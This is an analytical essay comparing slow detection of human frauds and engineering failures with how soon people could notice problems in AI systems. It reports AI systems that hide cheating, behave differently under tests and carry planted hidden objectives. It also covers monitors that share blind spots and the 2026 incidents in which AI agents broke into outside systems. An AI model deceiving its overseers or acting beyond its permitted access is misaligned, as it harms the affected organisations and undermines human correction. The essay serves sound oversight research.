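The official has 1,070 letters, most of which may be worded with equal confidence. If one of the 80 companies later collapses, a journalist will find the letter that warned about it and ask how anyone could have ignored something so clear.

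But a low chance that an alarm is true isn't a good reason to ignore it when checking is cheap. If each check costs $20,000 and reliably finds any problem, checking all 1,070 alarms costs about $21 million. If finding a problem in time saves $10 million, checking the 80 true alarms saves $800 million. Even in the top row of the table, where more than 99% of the alarms are false, the checks would save more than they cost.

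Repeated alarms also deserve more weight than single ones. If two people raise alarms independently, the regulator will receive both alarms for 64 of the companies with a problem and 99 of the sound ones, so the chance of a real problem rises from 7% to 39%. With three independent alarms, it is 84%. The SEC received six substantive complaints connected with Madoff. They were not all specific or fully independent, but an official who had seen them together should have been much more worried than one who saw only the latest.

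There is little evidence on how often warnings raised in practice turn out to be false, and the figures vary widely. NASA's aviation reporting system issues about one safety alert for every 400 reports, although a report can be accurate without justifying an alert. When reviewers checked serious software vulnerabilities reported by Anthropic's model, they confirmed about nine in ten. The inquiries into the four main cases do not show how many similar warnings about other companies proved wrong, so we cannot tell from them how unusual the ignored warnings looked at the time.

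Saying that a problem was obvious only in hindsight is a poor excuse when a warning pointed to an easy check with a clear answer. Markopolos asked the SEC to contact Madoff's trading partners. When the Boeing representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor, the correct answer was available in the design documents.

Inaction is easier to excuse when the evidence was ambiguous. Before the Challenger launch, engineers warned about the cold but did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Even then, waiting for a warmer day would have done NASA very little harm compared with losing a shuttle. The FBI's 2004 warning about mortgage fraud was much harder to act on, because a strong response would have meant restricting lending across the country during a housing boom.

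## Would people notice serious problems in AI systems sooner?

Developers and researchers now give AI systems work that is hard for them to check. If overseers took years to recognise the problems at Enron, at Madoff's firm and in the 737 MAX, the people who oversee AI might take years too. That conclusion depends on several steps:

1. Overseers have often taken years to recognise serious problems in opaque expert work.
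2. They took so long partly because they could not judge the work.
3. People who oversee AI systems cannot judge some of the systems' work either.
4. Nothing about AI, or about how people oversee it, makes up for that.
5. So people will often take years to recognise serious problems in AI systems.

There is good evidence that serious problems can go undetected for a long time, although famous cases exaggerate the delay and the typical fraud against an employer lasts about a year. The evidence that concealment lengthens delays is stronger than the evidence that difficulty does. For example, one letter to the share depository would probably have exposed Madoff. If concealment and weak incentives cause most of the delay, how hard problems in AI systems are to find matters less than whether the systems hide their mistakes and whether the companies that build them want to look.

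People who write about AI risk disagree mainly about the third and fourth steps. Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring how long a problem goes undetected, since an AI system can do a lot of work, and a lot of harm, in a few days.

### Clients who cannot judge their experts

Some researchers hope that AI will do most alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) thinks people would then be like clients who hire an expert in a field they know nothing about.

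Wentworth starts from a comic video in which a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth considers the video too optimistic, because this client has at least found an honest expert who understands the subject. An equally ignorant client might just as easily hire someone clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems, and would not be able to tell the difference.

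In his main example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague with tools for examining the model's internals reports that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, so he trusts the answer. None of them notices that a prediction about typical text is not evidence of whether the plan will work.

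Wentworth's clients also don't notice that they have failed, so they can't follow the usual approach of seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The failure would then go undetected until it did visible harm or an outsider spotted it.

A reviewer of the essay replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 times 97 works. If checking were no easier, the reviewer argued, someone who had solved alignment would be no more persuasive than someone with a wrong solution.

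That seems right for many problems, but some are harder to check for than a wrong multiplication. A person checking a multiplication knows what a right answer looks like, while someone inspecting the conductive kite would have to think of power lines that aren't in the drawings. The reviewer also concedes that an overconfident company might ask its own AI for advice and follow the AI's overconfident plan.

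Wentworth proposes that the clients learn more about the subject, and he expects even partial knowledge to help. The Madoff inquiries partly support this. The SEC had specialists who would have known to find out who held the assets, but it sent examiners who didn't know to check.

### Systems that behave well only when measured

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) worries about AI systems that deceive their overseers. He compares them to Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while officials disqualified many of his competitors for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had doped throughout his career and hidden it unusually well.

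Suppose an AI system cheats on some of its tasks and its developer trains it to stop. The developer then catches fewer cheats. Karnofsky points out that the system may have become more honest, or it may have become better at hiding the cheating. Ordinary checks would look the same in both cases:

| | Tasks on which the system cheats | Cheats that ordinary checks catch | Cheats expected in a full audit of 50 random tasks |
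|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 in 1,000 | 60 | 5 |
| After training, if the system is more honest | 20 in 1,000 | 12 | 1 |
| After training, if it hides cheating better | 100 in 1,000 | 12 | 5 |

The last column shows why Karnofsky suggests random audits with extra effort as a partial remedy. The column assumes auditors recognise every cheat in the tasks they examine, but they may miss some if the work is opaque.

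Audits help less with what Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's king gives his kingdom to the two daughters who flatter him, and they show their contempt once he has no power. Overseers can test an AI system only while they can still correct it, so they never observe how it would behave if they couldn't correct it. Volkswagen's software also behaved differently during tests, but engineers could drive the cars on an ordinary road and measure the exhaust. Nobody can safely run a similar trial in which an AI system actually escapes human control.

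When Karnofsky wrote, researchers had few AI systems that seemed able to deceive their supervisors. By 2026, some models could recognise a test and change their behaviour. According to *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), this was already threatening the validity of some audits. The report, for the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts.

### Would small failures come first?

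Some AI researchers are more hopeful because they expect that before any AI system does catastrophic damage, a weaker one will do limited damage for the same reason, and people will notice, understand the cause and fix it. They also argue that a system that works against its overseers must at some point have learned that doing so was worthwhile, which gives the overseers a chance to catch it early.

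Critics reply that some failures may appear only in very capable systems. For example, a company might train an AI sales assistant to get high customer ratings. A weak assistant can raise its ratings only by helping customers, but a more capable one might work out how to post fake ratings. The company could not have learned about this from the weak assistant's record.

Small failures can shorten the warning lag, but they don't guarantee that anyone will act. In the human cases, staff at General Motors and NASA came to accept stalling cars and eroded O-rings, and the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

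### Does research on delegation predict disaster?

Economists have written a lot about what happens when people delegate work to agents they cannot fully observe. Suppose a manager would run a shop for £40,000 a year, but the owner pays him £50,000 because she can't see how hard he works and wants him to have a job worth keeping. The extra £10,000 is an "agency rent".

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) argues that this research gives no reason to expect catastrophe from AI. He thinks losses from delegation plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the work delegated, so someone who delegates twice as much gets twice the value and loses twice as much. Economists have not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses still tend to be modest.

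Hanson was answering the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit or few complaints, while people gradually lose what they actually want. Christiano suggested that there might never be a moment when people agreed that something had gone wrong.

The two sides use almost the same analogy. Karnofsky borrows his from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it without seeing any references. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to help run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable advisers to choose from. An important difference may be that a young monarch might have courts, rival ministers and relatives who would notice a theft.

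Carlier and Davidson examined the economics in more detail in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied very large agency rents, and he said it didn't. He expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents, grow influential and perhaps later come into conflict with people. Models of delegation measure the rents an agent can extract, but not how it uses them.

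They also found that the vast majority of models assume that the person delegating knows everything the agent could do. The shop's owner knows that her manager might be lazy, but the model doesn't allow for him doing something she has never thought of. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI system whose owner rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide. If the owner thinks it can only do this by capturing carbon, but it knows of a chemical reaction that would reduce carbon dioxide and also kill everyone, she could reward it for killing everyone. Garrett said economists pay little attention to such cases because the result follows so directly from the assumptions.

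Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the agent was more rational than the person who hired it, and most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. They concluded that this research provides little evidence for or against catastrophe.

That conclusion seems fair, but Hanson still has a narrower point. People often do well by hiring experts they can't fully judge, so being unable to judge an expert isn't enough to predict disaster. But the models Hanson relies on largely rule out by assumption the long period of ignorance that made Madoff's fraud so costly.

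### Which kinds of work can people evaluate?

Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI. He distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. For example, someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because physics professors wrote it.

To compare how hard different kinds of work are to judge directly, he sorts them into three groups:

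| Kind of work | How people judge it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A clear numerical score | Predicting the next words of internet text |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematical proofs | Biology, physics and much of alignment research |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and overall safety strategies |

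Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of judging normal science because experiments eventually settle many disagreements. He considers their record on conceptual research fairly weak, since experts can disagree for generations without finding out who was right.

The human cases differ in how easily people could check the question at issue. Checking whether Chewco had enough outside equity meant comparing a number with a rule. Boeing could, and did, test in a simulator how a pilot would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. But analysts who disagreed in 2005 about whether American house prices could fall nationwide had little except argument to go on until prices fell.

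Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic. He thinks AI systems could first do a lot of experimental alignment research, which people can evaluate, and that some of this research would produce better ways of evaluating the rest. Companies that want to sell AI for medicine or engineering will also have to find out whether its work is good, so they have a commercial reason to solve much of the evaluation problem.

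Carlsmith also describes several obstacles. Human researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. They can usually assume that a colleague is at least trying to do good work, but they may have less evidence that an AI system is. Dividing a hard problem into easy pieces may not help. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could assess new research in string theory, even if each worker checked only a small part.

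Carlsmith at first leaves out systems that deliberately sabotage their work, which he treats as a separate and serious problem. This matters for the comparison with fraud because his three groups describe how hard it is to find honest mistakes, while a deceptive system could also falsify an experiment or a score.

### Copies, logs and missing colleagues

Problems could be much easier to find in AI systems than in human experts. A developer can give identical copies of an AI system the same task thousands of times and change one detail, whereas nobody can run Enron again with a different finance director. If a system fails at random on one task in 10,000, 30,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A human employee might need decades to do that many tasks.

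A developer can also record everything a system does. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and Taylor and colleagues call this text the most informative signal overseers have today. A similar record of what Andrew Fastow was thinking in 1999 would have helped investigators.

But the text is useful only while it reflects what the system is doing, and Taylor and colleagues expect it to do so less reliably in future. They identify more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. For example, future systems might store memories in a form people cannot read, or keep learning after their developers have finished testing them. The methods that might replace today's checks are not yet ready.

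Employees' tips expose many ordinary frauds, but an AI system may have no human colleagues to report it. If an AI system takes over a whole accounts department, no clerk will wonder why the same supplier sends an invoice every Friday. The developer's staff can still report problems they know about, and AI systems sometimes admit to bad behaviour when asked. Researchers are trying to train models to confess more reliably, but these methods are at an early stage.

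Training can also make an AI system's mistakes harder to spot, a problem that has no close equivalent in the human cases. A bookkeeper's honest mistakes don't usually become less visible over time. Developers often train a system by rewarding answers that people approve of. Suppose 10 of its first 100 reports contain a serious mistake, and reviewers spot six of them. Training then discourages the six they spotted but rewards the four they missed. After many rounds, the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers can't see, even though nobody intended to hide anything.

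Extra checkers help less if they all use similar methods. Delegation Risk Framework's *Historical Case Studies*, an anonymous web page comparing Enron, the rating agencies and Boeing with AI, notes that three rating agencies failed together because they used similar models and the same data. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and two monitors built from similar models could miss the same problems.

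### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can test overseers by putting a problem into an AI system and seeing whether anyone finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) taught a language model about errors in the automated scoring that developers use to train such models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model came to favour whatever it had learned the scoring would reward, including behaviour the researchers had not directly trained.

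Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that had access to the model's internal workings and training data identified the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

This is encouraging because a successful team had to explain strange behaviour in a system far more complicated than Enron's accounts. The fourth team's failure also suggests that access matters as much as skill. The firms that suspected Madoff were skilled, but only the SEC could demand the depository's records.

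The experiment doesn't show that auditors would find three-quarters of real problems, because all four teams examined the same model with the same flaw. They also knew they were taking part in an audit. The SEC's examiners would probably have done better if somebody had told them to assume Madoff's returns were suspicious and find out why.

Taylor, speaking for himself and not his institute, calls current oversight "not great, not terrible". He thinks investigators can usually find a hidden goal that developers have planted if the model is aware of it. Problems that the model cannot report, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, are usually much harder to catch.

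### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough measure of how soon people notice serious problems in AI systems outside the laboratory. They involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help. Agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

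The developer is the main overseer in each case because it had the power to stop its own agents. The date of recognition is therefore when the developer learned what the agents had done, which can be weeks before it told anyone else.

| Incident | Onset | Developer recognised it | Delay before recognition | Developer told those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 18–20 July | 7–9 days | About 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
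| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | At most 54 days | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | April, for the earliest | 24 July | About 3 to 4 months | 27 July | 30 July |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, which relies on Reuters reporting, cites unnamed people who say OpenAI's staff found the evidence in their logs on the weekend of 18–19 July. OpenAI said the reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) cites an OpenAI presentation in which the company said it learned of its role when it contacted Hugging Face. That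 would mean OpenAI learned of its role on about 20 July.

Later findings suggest this delay was longer. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the activity went beyond what its report described. They found no evidence that the probing led to a breach at the time. If the probing counts as the start of the problem, OpenAI took a little over two months to recognise it, rather than about a week.

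OpenAI had also seen other, smaller failures before the Hugging Face breach, but they didn't prevent it. Its technical report describes unexpected communication between its agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. By its own account, it reviewed 141,006 past test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July and Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. O'Neill and Ghaffary's *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had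 noticed anything before then.

OpenAI's security team recorded the Medicare breach during a review of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticises OpenAI's delay and says investigators will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent saw patients' records.

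Even the longest of these delays is much shorter than the 12-month median for frauds against employers. But any AI incident discovered by late 2026 was bound to be fairly recent, and the table can't include one that will take five years to discover. A developer may also replace a model within a year or two, so some problems could end before anyone finds them. In the two-rate model, this would make the delays in known cases shorter without making overseers any better at finding problems.

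The work in these incidents was also mostly easy to understand. It takes little expertise to see that something has gone wrong when a log shows an AI agent entering a stranger's computer system. The incidents resemble Chewco, where the papers stayed in the files until somebody had a reason to read them. An AI research assistant that made its safety results look slightly better than they were would be much harder to catch, because a reviewer could read the whole log and still approve it.

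### Calendar time or amount of scrutiny?

Anthropic's earliest breach stayed hidden for at least 12 weeks, but the company found it within about a day of starting to look. The 12 weeks are a measure of how long the problem lasted, while the search time is closer to a measure of how hard it was to find.

Suppose each hour of careful checking has a 1% chance of exposing a flaw, so that finding it takes 100 hours on average. That would take more than eight years for an overseer who checks for an hour a month, but only ten days for one who checks for ten hours a day. Past cases might therefore overstate how long problems in AI systems would go undetected, because overseers could use computers to do years of checking in a weekend. AI models have already found software bugs that people had missed for decades.

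Scrutiny is probably the better measure for comparing overseers, but only if the checking could have exposed the problem. SEC staff spent months examining Madoff for front-running, and another year of the same work would have brought them no closer to finding the Ponzi scheme. More review doesn't help if reviewers can't recognise the flaw when they see it. This is why Wentworth's argument is stronger for conceptual research than for break-ins.

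The harm from a flawed AI system depends on how much it does before somebody stops it. If 1,000 copies work around the clock for ten days, they put in 240,000 hours, or about 120 years of full-time work for one person. Catching a fraud within ten days would be an excellent result, but taking that long to catch a problem in an AI system could be far too slow.

People still have to decide what to do, even when checking is faster. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal reached Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, at an address for security tips from the public. According to Information Age, staff first saw it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and began checking it after the weekend. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on the following Saturday, nine days after the e-mail arrived.
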